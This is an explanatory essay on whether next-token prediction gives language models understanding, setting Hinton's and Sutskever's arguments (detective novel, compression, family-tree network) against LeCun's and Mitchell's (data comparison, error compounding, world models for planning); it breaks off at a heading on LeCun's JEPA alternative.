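# Hinton and Sutskever versus LeCun and Mitchell on whether next-token prediction yields understanding

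## What the dispute is about

A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that is first trained to predict text. Given part of a web page or a book, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. ChatGPT and its competitors all began this way. These systems now write software, pass bar exams and solve olympiad mathematics, and AI researchers disagree about whether the systems understand any of it.

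Four researchers have come to represent the two sides. Geoffrey Hinton, professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, helped work out how neural networks learn and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for that work. His former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025 and is now a professor at New York University and executive chairman of AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers LLMs a dead end. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, studies abstraction and analogy in people and machines.

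The dispute is over whether a network that learns to predict text thereby comes to understand the text and the world it describes. Hinton and Sutskever hold that a network cannot predict text beyond a certain quality without understanding. Sutskever's example is predicting the culprit's name in a detective novel that breaks off just before the name appears. LeCun doubts that text contains enough information about the physical world. Mitchell suspects that much of the networks' success comes from heuristics, narrow rules that give the right answer in familiar cases without capturing why it is right. LeCun writes in the slides of his 2026 lecture *World Models* that there is "no question" that machines will eventually surpass humans, but he denies that this kind of training will get them there.

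### How next-token prediction works

A program first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one may be split into several. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how the network turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic and ends with a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training then compares those probabilities with the token that came next. If the network gave that token probability *p*, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is zero when *p* is 1, one bit when *p* is 1/2, and one bit more for each further halving.

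For example, the network might have to predict every word after the first in the sentence "The ice melted in the sun". The probabilities here are invented to give round numbers.

| Text so far | Next token | *p* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | ice | 1/1024 | 10 bits |
| The ice | melted | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| The ice melted | in | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| The ice melted in | the | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| The ice melted in the | sun | 1/4 | 2 bits |

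The total is 20 bits, or 4 bits per token. "Ice" takes many bits because almost anything can follow "The", and insight would help little. But a network could give "sun" a high probability either because something inside the network captures that warmth melts ice, or merely because "melted in the sun" is a common phrase.

The network contains numbers called weights, which start out random, as the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* For each weight, the training procedure calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If this raises the probability of "sun" from 1/4 to 1/2, its loss falls from two bits to one. The procedure then repeats with the next passage. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text contains them. LeCun estimates that training usually uses 30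 trillion tokens of text, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day.

The loss never reaches zero, because text is not fully predictable. Suppose that passages like this one continue with "sun" half the time and with "heat" and "glass" a quarter of the time each. A network achieves the lowest possible average loss, 1.5 bits, by giving exactly those probabilities. A more confident network, with 0.9 on "sun" and 0.05 on each of the others, would have an average loss of about 2.2 bits.

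This formula does not depend on how the network arrives at its probabilities. A network full of stored phrases and one with a working model of heat and ice would have the same loss if they assigned the same probabilities. The mechanics alone therefore cannot settle the dispute for either side, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) counts it as an error to treat next-token prediction as proof that a system merely manipulates symbols. Hinton and Sutskever's position also requires that, at a low enough loss, stored phrases are no longer sufficient and the network must have something like the working model. Their opponents do not accept this.

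### What prediction can take credit for

Next-token prediction on a huge body of text is now only the first stage of training, called pretraining. The models of 2026 also go through reinforcement learning, where they write whole answers rather than match text that somebody else wrote. A person, a second model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs or a sum is right) scores each answer, and training then changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable.

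Reinforcement learning complicates the argument for both sides. LLMs reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats as one of the surprises of the field, but those models had been through reinforcement learning, so their proofs are poor evidence about what prediction achieves by itself. Networks trained only to predict are a cleaner test, and the best known is Othello-GPT, a small network trained on the moves of a board game. However, a network with random weights would almost never write an answer worth rewarding, so the success of reinforcement learning still depends in good part on pretraining, though how much is unsettled.

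### Four meanings of "understanding"

Queloz and Beckmann give a good example of why the dispute is about more than the word "understanding". A doctor has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. Even if she calls everything the model does pattern-matching, she still needs to know whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or only the way people write about it, which is a question about understanding even if she doesn't use the word. But people do use the word for at least four different things, and a model could have some of them without the others.

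In the least demanding sense, understanding is competent behaviour, which means that the system correctly answers questions about a text, including questions it has not seen before. Researchers had this sense in mind when they named a standard set of tests the General Language Understanding Evaluation.

Others use "understanding" to mean having an internal world model, a representation of how some part of the world is arranged and how it works, which the system can use to answer questions. Correct behaviour does not guarantee that a system has one. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored list of move sequences. It would be odd to credit such a program with a model of the game. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding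 in Large Language Models*, also distinguish degrees of understanding: having a concept, keeping track of facts as they change, and finding a compact principle that connects the facts and makes memorizing them unnecessary.

A third use of "understanding" requires a link between words and perception or action, which philosophers call grounding. In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) give the example that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas an LLM can connect the word only to other words. *Language writ large*, a 2025 article built around a dialogue with ChatGPT, also argues that LLMs completely lack the sensory and bodily connection between words and things, however well they perform. A house cat, by contrast, perceives and acts, and LeCun credits it with highly complex plans, but it cannot answer a question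 about a paragraph.

Finally, some people use "understanding" only where there is conscious experience, meaning that it feels like something to grasp a sentence. This sense is the hardest of the four to test and the least relevant to whether a diagnosis is right.

Sutskever mostly uses "understanding" to mean having an internal world model. Mitchell quotes him in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* as calling text "a projection of the world" and saying that a network trained to predict text learns "a compressed, abstract, usable representation" of that world. Hinton believes much the same, according to Quanta Magazine's *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*. He has also argued that some chatbots have subjective experience, but his argument about prediction does not depend on that claim.

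LeCun's standard for understanding is an internal model together with perception and action. He grants LLMs some understanding. In a 2022 essay that Mitchell and Krakauer quote, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning called it "a shallow understanding" and argued that it would stay shallow.

Mitchell, too, focuses mainly on internal models, which she calls "compressed, simulatable models of how aspects of the world work", and she wants them to capture causes. She is the least committed of the four. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether talk of understanding in LLMs is a category error, whether LLMs form something like human concepts without physical experience, and whether huge systems of correlations might serve the same function as understanding, or even be a new, nonhuman form of it. These questions correspond fairly closely to grounding, internal models and competent behaviour.

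### Two meanings of "world model"

So the main disagreement is over internal models, and here too the terminology is ambiguous. According to Quanta Magazine, the idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of reality in its head and uses it to try out alternatives. Researchers now use "world model" for either the model itself or the process of trying out alternatives.

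In the weaker sense, a world model only has to represent how things stand. Li and colleagues give an exact version. Let *w* be the state of the world, α(*w*) the input that reaches the network, and *f*₁ the part of the network up to some layer. That layer contains a world model if a simple function *g* satisfies

*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*),

where φ(*w*) is a simplified picture of the world. For a robot vacuum cleaner, *w* is the living room, α(*w*) the camera image and φ(*w*) the robot's place on a floor plan. The function *g* is what researchers call a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a given fact off a network's internal activity. It has to be simple, because a complicated *g* could work out the answer by itself. Li and colleagues add that an equally simple function must not be able to read the same fact off the raw input, or else the network has learned nothing. Their example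 from language is a network that Alec Radford, Sutskever and a colleague trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which the activity of a single neuron indicated whether the reviewer was pleased.

LeCun uses "world model" in a stronger sense. His world model takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome as an abstract description of the state that leaves out some of the detail. It computes the next state *s*′ = *F*(*s*, *a*) from a state *s* and an action *a*. Planning then means searching for a series of actions whose predicted end state is the desired one. His example is a man in a New York office who wants to be in Paris. At a coarse level, the man predicts that a taxi will take him to the airport, and at a finer level, that going down to the street will get him the taxi.

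Much of the misunderstanding between the two sides comes from their different definitions of "world model". Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of theirs, so a network could fully satisfy it and still have no world model in LeCun's sense. Finding a board position inside a network answers the critics who say that LLMs only parrot their training text, but it does not yet answer LeCun's objection.

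Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has proposed a scale that ranks models by the questions people can use them to answer, which makes it more useful than either definition. Mitchell explains it with the solar system.

| Model | Can answer | Cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up table (a stored list of answers) | The questions on the list | Anything else |
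| Map | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Where will Mercury and Earth stand relative to each other at noon tomorrow? |
| Orrery (a mechanical model with moving planets) | Where will Mercury and Earth stand relative to each other at noon tomorrow? | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun had five percent more mass? |
| Simulator (computes motion from gravity) | How would Earth's orbit change if the Sun had five percent more mass? | Questions that depend on anything its physics leaves out |

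LeCun's definition belongs near the bottom of this table because the question about the Sun's mass concerns an intervention. In early 2025, Mitchell compared the spatial relations that networks learn from place names to maps, and LLMs' ability to track who is doing what in a story to an orrery. She knew of little evidence for detailed causal simulators. She also raised a difficulty that applies to the whole scale. A map is useful only to someone who can read it, and it is unclear what does the reading inside a network or a brain.

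### How researchers divided

The best-known survey of opinion is now dated, because it was conducted in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing whether some model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those who took a side, 51% agreed, with 61% agreeing in the United States and 31% in Europe. Agreement rose to 67% for models that also learn from images or other non-text data, which suggests that grounding mattered to many of them. The results cover 327 active researchers, about 5% of the survey's target population. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so two researchers who agreed on all the facts could have given opposite answers.

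Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers from a wider range of fields. Only 29% agreed that current LLM-based systems are intelligent. Yet only 36% ticked language understanding on a list of things that those systems lack, which Højer and colleagues take as a change from the even split in 2022. The comparison is weak because the earlier question was about what some future model could do, while the later one was about existing systems. Leaving a box unticked also doesn't show that a respondent thinks the systems have the ability, since 47% did not tick embodiment on the same list, although ChatGPT has no body.

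## Hinton's and Sutskever's case that good prediction requires understanding

Sutskever made the argument most directly in March 2023, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had suggested to him that a network trained to predict what people write could match people but never surpass them. Sutskever disagreed, saying that to predict the next token well, you have to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that the network learns statistics, but said those statistics result from people's thoughts, feelings and ideas, all of which he thought a network could deduce from text. It could then make a decent guess at what somebody wiser than any real person would write.

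Sutskever used the example of a detective novel in two other conversations. The first was in October 2022, when Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, asked him how prediction relates to understanding. The second was with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, in March 2023, the day after the release of GPT-4. Thompson (2023), in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, gives the transcript. The novel has a complicated plot, with many characters and clues, and on the last page the detective gathers everyone and begins to announce the culprit's name. Sutskever argued that predicting the name takes real understanding of the book, and that the better a network predicts text, the more it understands.

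In the conversation with Huang, Sutskever described text as a projection of the world. A projection loses information, as a shadow does, but shadows cast from many angles can together reveal an object's shape. He gave the example of colour, where networks trained only on text could still tell that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He therefore preferred to speak of an "exchange rate" between text and images rather than of things that text cannot teach. People hear perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and need their eyes to learn about the world, while a network can partly make up for having no eyes by reading trillions of words.

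### Prediction as compression

Sutskever gave a more technical version of the argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, transcribed in *On Ilya Sutskever's "A Theory of Unsupervised Learning"*. He starts from the well-known mathematical fact that a good predictor of text can be turned into a good compressor, and vice versa.

Suppose two people have identical copies of a network, and one wants to send the other a text in as few bits as possible. Both copies compute the same probabilities before each token, so the sender can use short codes for probable tokens and long codes for improbable ones, and the receiver can decode them. With the best possible code, a token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, and −log₂ *p* is the network's loss on that token. The sentence "The ice melted in the sun" had a loss of 20 bits after its first word, so the sender needs about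 20 bits for the rest of it. A code that gave every token in a vocabulary of 65,536 the same length would need 16 bits per token, or 80 bits in total.

The receiver also needs a copy of the network, and Sutskever included this cost:

total length = bits that describe the network + sum of −log₂ *p* over all tokens.

A network that stored the whole text would reduce the second term to zero but make the first as long as the text. A general rule that improves predictions in millions of passages adds little to the first term and greatly reduces the second. This is the main reason to expect good compression to favour general knowledge over stored phrases. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights also cannot hold 30 trillion tokens of training text word for word, because the weights take up 16 trillion bits and the text, at 16 bits per token, takes up 480 trillion. It does have room for a very large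 number of heuristics.

Sutskever's ideal compressor comes from Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how much information a piece of data contains. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*. Up to a small constant, no compressor *C* can beat it by more than the length of its own code:

*K*(*x*) ≤ length of *C*(*x*) + length of the program for *C*.

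A compressed file together with the program that unpacks it is itself a program that outputs *x*, so the shortest program that outputs *x* can be no longer than the two combined. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every *x*. But a neural network is in effect a small computer, and Sutskever proposed that training searches for a short program that it can run. Larger networks would then come closer to the shortest program.

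He used the same idea to explain why learning from one body of data helps with another. If a good compressor handles two files together, the result should be no longer than the combined length of the two files compressed separately, and the amount of space saved measures how much the files have in common. Given English and French text, the compressor could save space by working out how to translate between them.

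As evidence from outside language, Sutskever cited a 2020 OpenAI experiment in which networks learned to predict the next pixel of an image. As their predictions improved, probes could identify what the image showed more accurately. The method reached 99% on CIFAR-10, a standard test of small images in ten categories, but did not quite match the best methods of the time on ImageNet, a much larger collection.

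The theory is incomplete. Sutskever said that it still needs "lots of waving of hands" and does not explain why simple probes work. He also admitted that one can explain how GPT models continue a pattern without mentioning compression, since patterns in documents usually continue. The inequality is about the shortest program that exists, and it does not guarantee that adjusting weights step by step will find a program nearly as short.

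### What solving the crime is worth

The detective novel is a good test of the argument because the gain from solving the crime is easy to calculate. Suppose there are four suspects. A network that can't identify the culprit gives each name a probability of 1/4, for a loss of 2 bits on the name. A network that has solved the crime and gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.97 has a loss of about 0.04 bits. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that reduction of almost 2 bits averages only about 0.00002 bits per token. If the average loss is 2 bits per token, solving the crime reduces the total loss by about one part in 100,000, and slightly better prediction of commas could easily reduce it by more.

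A network can also do better than chance without solving the mystery. If the culprit in half of all such novels were the suspect with the strongest alibi, for example, the network could simply name that suspect. The table compares three networks' average loss on the culprit's name over many novels.

| How the network predicts | Probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 1/4 for each suspect | 2 bits |
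| Heuristic, right half the time | 1/2 for the suspect with the firmest alibi, 1/6 for each of the others | 1.79 bits |
| Solves the crime, right 97% of the time | 0.97 for one suspect, 0.01 for each of the others | 0.24 bits |

The heuristic achieves only a small part of the possible improvement in prediction, which supports Sutskever's case. However, plot summaries and reviews give away the endings of famous novels, and a network that has learned from them could give the culprit a probability of 0.97 without using a single clue. The test is therefore fair only if the novel is new to the network.

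The argument therefore shows that near-perfect prediction in new, well-constructed novels would require something equivalent to solving the crime, but not that any particular network can do this. The average loss cannot reveal this ability, because its effect is too small to detect among thousands of easier gains. One would have to measure how well the network predicts the culprits' names, or examine what happens inside it. Sutskever made a fairly modest claim to Greenberg. He called the argument "intuitive", said that a really good system might narrow the suspects down to two or three, and pointed out that understanding is a nebulous concept while prediction is easy to measure. That makes prediction a convenient training objective, but does not establish how closely prediction and understanding are related.

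Sutskever's side has a good reply. The ability to follow what each character knows and wants helps a network predict lies, accusations and changes of plan throughout a novel, not only on the last page, and it also helps with news reports and emails. Heuristics are narrow, so once a network has made the easy gains from them, much of the loss it can still reduce will come from cases where they fail.

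The compression argument allows a rough calculation. If only one token in 100,000 required such an ability, a training set of 30 trillion tokens would still contain 300 million of them. Saving 1.76 bits on each, the difference between the first and last rows of the table, would save over 500 million bits in total. A mechanism that used fewer than about 30 million 16-bit weights would therefore save more bits than it took up, and a network with a trillion weights has plenty of space for it. This makes it plausible that training produces some general mechanisms. But training does not minimize the total length directly, so a network could still end up with many heuristics where one mechanism would have been shorter.

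### Hinton's family-tree network

Hinton's case relies more on what a very small network learned than on what perfect prediction would require. He described the network in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) and *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986). The second paper popularized the standard method for training neural networks.

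The data came from two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each and the same structure. Hinton wrote the trees out as 104 three-term facts, such as "Colin, has-aunt, Jennifer", using twelve relationships such as father and niece. The network received the first two terms and had to produce the third. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input indicated that two people were similar. The input then passed through a layer with only six units for the 24 people and six for the relationships. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times, and kept the other four for testing.

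He then looked at which people activated each of the six units. One unit mainly distinguished the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family. None of the facts mentioned generations or branches. The network had found these features because they made the answers easier to predict. No unit encoded the sex of the first person, probably because it didn't help, since "aunt" already implies that the answer is a woman. Most of the units did not encode nationality, so an English person and the Italian in the same position had similar representations. What the network learned about one family could therefore carry over to the other.

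Hinton ran the procedure twice, starting from different random weights. The network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three of the four in the other. The test was tiny but harder than it looks, because the network had to pick the right people out of 24 and had never seen the first person in a test fact together with the correct answer, only with other answers. Simple correlations between the first person and the answer would therefore have favored wrong answers.

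The experiment shows that training a network to complete facts can give it features that describe how a small world is organized. This is close to the weaker sense of a world model, and it is a counterexample to the idea that prediction can only produce a list of associations. But Hinton had chosen a world with very regular rules and a network narrow enough to make shared features useful. Paccanaro and Hinton (2001), in *Learning Hierarchical Structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, later reported a different method that generalized better on family relationships than any published before it, so ordinary training had not found all the structure even in this small world. In 1986 Hinton also preferred to describe a unit by listing the people who activated it, which avoided "awkward questions" about whether the network really understood what "old" means.

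He now answers yes to those questions. In a January 2026 lecture in Hobart, he presented the family-tree network as a tiny language model and the ancestor of today's LLMs (summarized in Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*, 2026). The main similarity is that nobody supplies the features in either. *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983* (Wright, 2026) quotes Hinton's 2018 remark that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

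### Understanding as fitting words together

The family-tree network could give each name a single fixed representation, but this does not work for ordinary language. Hinton pointed out in a 1986 footnote that a word like "bank" is ambiguous, so its meaning depends on the rest of the sentence. His current account of understanding is about how the other words in a sentence affect a word's meaning.

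In Hinton's account, an LLM represents each word as a feature vector, a list of numbers that records how strongly the word has each of thousands of features. At first, the vector for "bank" is a compromise between the word's possible meanings. Each layer of the network adjusts the vectors based on one another, so "river" nearby would push "bank" towards the meaning of a shore. Hinton compares words to shape-changing Lego blocks with thousands of dimensions, whose hands must fit into the gloves of other words. In his view, understanding a sentence consists of "associating mutually compatible feature vectors with the words" in it.

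Hinton illustrates this with an invented verb, in the sentence "She scrummed him with the frying pan". Most people immediately take "scrummed" to mean something like "hit". They have no stored meaning to look up, so the meaning has to come from what would fit with "she", "him" and "frying pan". The example is good evidence against the view that understanding a word means retrieving a definition. It is weaker evidence that LLMs understand as people do, because a network could arrive at "hit" from the verbs that usually appear in sentences of this form. Hinton would answer that a network stores such regularities as features, and the family trees show that features can capture more than which pairs of words occur together. But his account requires only that the words fit one another, not that they fit anything outside the text, so somebody who thinks that understanding needs grounding will think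 it leaves out the main thing.

Hinton's answer to people who call LLMs "just autocomplete" depends on the same account. In a 2023 interview, WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he asked what happens when someone is halfway through writing a sentence and the next word comes to mind without the writer knowing why. He said that learned patterns of brain activity draw analogies with many other things the writer knows, so choosing a word "involves more or less everything you ever learned". Doing autocomplete properly, he said, requires understanding how the world works. Sutskever agrees, but as with the detective novel, this leaves open how well a given model predicts the next word.

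Hinton goes further than Sutskever by claiming that LLMs understand "pretty much the same way we do". His first reason is that researchers originally built networks of this kind to model human thought. His second is that people also make things up. John Dean, President Nixon's former lawyer, testified under oath about Watergate meetings that never took place. He gave plausible details and didn't know that tapes existed. According to Hinton, human memory reconstructs events, and LLMs produce false statements by much the same process.

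Neither reason is strong evidence. A model can start out as a theory of the mind and turn out to be wrong, and two systems can make similar mistakes for different reasons. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that their training procedure was not a plausible model of how brains learn. People and LLMs might still represent meanings in similar ways after learning them differently, but this needs separate evidence.

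### Later statements

In November 2025, Sutskever told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He said a fifteen-year-old has learned from a tiny fraction of the data models are trained on and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply" and does not make the mistakes models make. In one of his examples, a model introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second. He did not think evolution could explain people's advantage in mathematics and programming, which are too recent, so he concluded that people probably have a better way of learning.

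This is compatible with Sutskever's 2023 claim, which was about what follows if a network predicts well enough, since a network can fall short of that. In the same interview he still described the data for pretraining as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". He blamed part of the problem on reinforcement learning, because companies tend to choose exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared the result to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and then has a less successful career than a talented student who practised for 100.

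But the remarks do weaken Sutskever's claim to Huang that understanding keeps increasing as prediction improves. If a model trained on trillions of words still has shallower knowledge than a teenager, then either its predictions are not yet good enough or better prediction brings less understanding than he had suggested. He did not say which. He no longer expected scale to settle the matter, and doubted that a hundredfold increase would transform everything. His remarks are also a problem for Hinton, because if models and people generalize so differently, they probably do not understand in quite the same way.

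Hinton has become more emphatic. In June 2026 he called the "stochastic parrot" view, that LLMs string words together by probability without grasping their meaning, "complete nonsense", and argued that "you can't answer a question unless you understand the question" (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI understanding*). Taken literally this is false, because a pocket calculator answers questions about sums. Hinton's point is that people can ask a chatbot about anything, which no calculator or stored list could handle. He was also impressed that earlier models could explain why a joke was funny. This is a reasonable argument that chatbots behave competently across a very wide range of questions, and it makes a pure look-up table very implausible. But we can't tell from it how much of the competence comes from heuristics, and we can learn little from it about prediction alone, because chatbots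 have also been trained with reinforcement learning.

In the same interview Hinton said of current models, "I believe they're already conscious". Kantrowitz (2026), in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*, reports his reasoning that researchers write that a chatbot was "aware" they were testing it, and in everyday language "aware" means conscious. But the word can also mean only that a system has some information and acts on it, and critics replied that a model can detect a test without experiencing anything. Hinton says he rarely mentions this belief because it distracts people from his warnings about safety.

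The claim goes beyond his case about prediction. He had already made a similar one in 2025, when he said LLMs are "quite close" to humans in consciousness. The University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton discusses promise and perils of AI at Toronto Tech Week* reports that his former protégé Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, disagreed with him on stage and called the systems "more conscious than a rock and less conscious than a tree".

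## LeCun's and Mitchell's case against

LeCun agrees with Hinton and Sutskever that prediction can produce understanding, but he doubts that predicting text one token at a time can produce much understanding of the physical world. He told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) that he spent at least ten years training networks to predict what happens next in a video, hoping they would come to understand that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently. He was surprised that such a simple form of prediction worked so well for text.

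In a May 2026 interview, Unsupervised Learning's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm*, LeCun discussed why his views had diverged from Hinton's. Part of the divergence comes from Hinton's own change of position, since in 1986 he still avoided the question of what his network really understood.

Mitchell's doubts are mostly about the evidence. She wants to know whether a model that gives the right answer used a method that would still work if the question changed.

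### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun's best-known argument compares the data that LLMs and children learn from. A large LLM learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second.

| Learner | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | 20 to 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes | 60 to 90 terabytes |
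| Four-year-old | 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes | about 115 terabytes |

In a 2025 debate with Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, LeCun added that children learn within months about gravity and object permanence (that things still exist when out of sight), while no robot can clear a dinner table. The Decoder's report on the debate gave the optic nerve's rate as 20 megabytes a second, but its total of 10¹⁴ bytes fits only the lower figure.

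The comparison counts bytes, but most of what the eyes take in is repetition. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes and learns almost nothing from the last 118. The same amount of text would be 40 million tokens, or about 400 long novels. Redundancy is partly useful, since a network can only learn to predict things that depend on what it has already seen. But with so much of it, 115 terabytes of vision could easily contain less usable information than 90 terabytes of text.

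People who are blind from birth are a more serious problem for the argument. They receive almost none of those 115 terabytes, yet they understand the world, including a good deal about what other people see. LeCun could fairly answer that they learn about weight, shape and solidity by touching, hearing and moving. But that answer no longer relies on the amount of data, since blind and sighted children take in very different amounts. They share the ability to act on things and find out what happens, so the data argument depends on LeCun's separate argument about actions.

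Brown did not dispute the figures. He compared prediction to evolution, where a rule as simple as leaving more offspring produced great complexity, and he saw no sign that larger models had stopped improving. He added that models solve Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers have found unprogrammed pathways for arithmetic inside networks. The comparison with evolution is a good answer to the claim that a simple objective can only have simple results. It is less effective against LeCun, who objects to learning from text, because organisms evolved in contact with the physical world. The Olympiad results are better evidence of ability, but reinforcement learning also contributed to them.

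### Whether long answers must go wrong

In lectures from 2023 on, LeCun also argued that LLMs are unreliable for a mathematical reason. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and that the model can never recover. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ.

With *e* = 0.01, this gives 37% for an answer of 100 tokens and 0.004% for one of 1,000.

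The arithmetic is right, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not independent, since a few tokens in an answer involve a real choice and most merely carry it out. Models also notice mistakes and correct them. Suppose that a model which has gone off course has a probability *r* of getting back with each further token. In a long answer, the share of the time it spends on course then settles at

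*r* / (*e* + *r*).

With *e* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.1, that is 91%, however long the answer gets. LeCun's formula is the special case where *r* is zero.

Measurements of what models can do also go against the formula. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the horizon of the best models doubled every four months in METR's original results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially. A doubling every four months is an eightfold increase in a year, so if longer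 tasks need proportionally more tokens, *e* would have to fall to an eighth of its value each year. If a task at the limit of a model's horizon took 100,000 tokens (an assumed figure), the formula would require *e* to be about one in 144,000. The success rate alone can't rule out such a small *e*, but the formula would then give little reason to worry about answers of ordinary length.

However, the time horizons do not show that next-token prediction solved the problem. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning, and on software tasks they can run their programs and see what fails, which should make *r* much higher. Results are worse where no such check exists. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So LeCun may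 have been right that uncorrected errors build up but wrong that LLMs could not learn to correct them.

### Predicting the consequences of actions

LeCun's most important argument is about planning, and it uses his stronger sense of "world model." Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which he said that almost none of the currently popular AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He called acting without such predictions "a very bad way to produce an action" and possibly a dangerous one.

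LeCun argues that a system with a world model can search for actions that lead to its goal, even in situations it has never encountered. A pure LLM writes the plan token by token, with no separate step that compares the expected result with the goal. LeCun told Manyika that developers therefore have to train LLMs for every kind of situation, which is impossible because there is no end to the questions people can ask. Eventually somebody asks an unusual one, he said, and a system that had seemed amazingly smart "suddenly looks totally stupid".

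But an LLM can do something similar in words. If someone describes a full glass on a tablecloth and asks what happens when a child slowly drags the cloth off the table, a good model will answer that the glass goes over the edge. It has predicted the next state from a state and an action. The model can also write down several plans, predict how each would turn out and pick one. LeCun accepts that some systems generate many candidates and use a second network to choose the best, much as Go programs do, but says they are "no longer pure LLMs". This distinction is reasonable when asking what next-token prediction achieves alone, but it matters less when asking whether systems built on LLMs can plan. It is hard to see how a model could finish a long programming task without some form of planning.

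LeCun's remarks in Seoul on 12 October 2026 were more careful than the phrase "dead end" suggests. Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports him as saying that LLMs do not *reliably* understand physical laws or predict what actions will lead to. Jo's *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world* (2026) reports that he granted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but said robots still struggle with chores that a ten-year-old can do untrained. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) adds his explanation that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, unlike most of what happens in the real world. 박's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (2026) quotes him as saying that, apart from mathematics and software, AI replays knowledge that people have accumulated.

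That is a large exception, because mathematics and software both demand long chains of reasoning about new problems, and the mathematical results of 2026 would be hard to describe as replay. Predictability doesn't explain the success very well either, since nobody can predict the key step of a hard proof before finding it. LeCun gave Manyika a better explanation in another context. A computer can run a program or check a proof, so training can reward the answers that work. If this is the reason, the limit on LLMs depends less on whether a subject is made of words than on how easily someone can check the answers.

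Robots' failures at household tasks are weaker evidence against LLMs than LeCun suggests. A robot might fail to load a dishwasher because it has poor hands or too little practice at moving, and we can infer little from its failure about whether an LLM understands a paragraph about dishwashers. The failure does count against LLMs if understanding requires perception and action, as LeCun believes.

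### JEPA, LeCun's alternative

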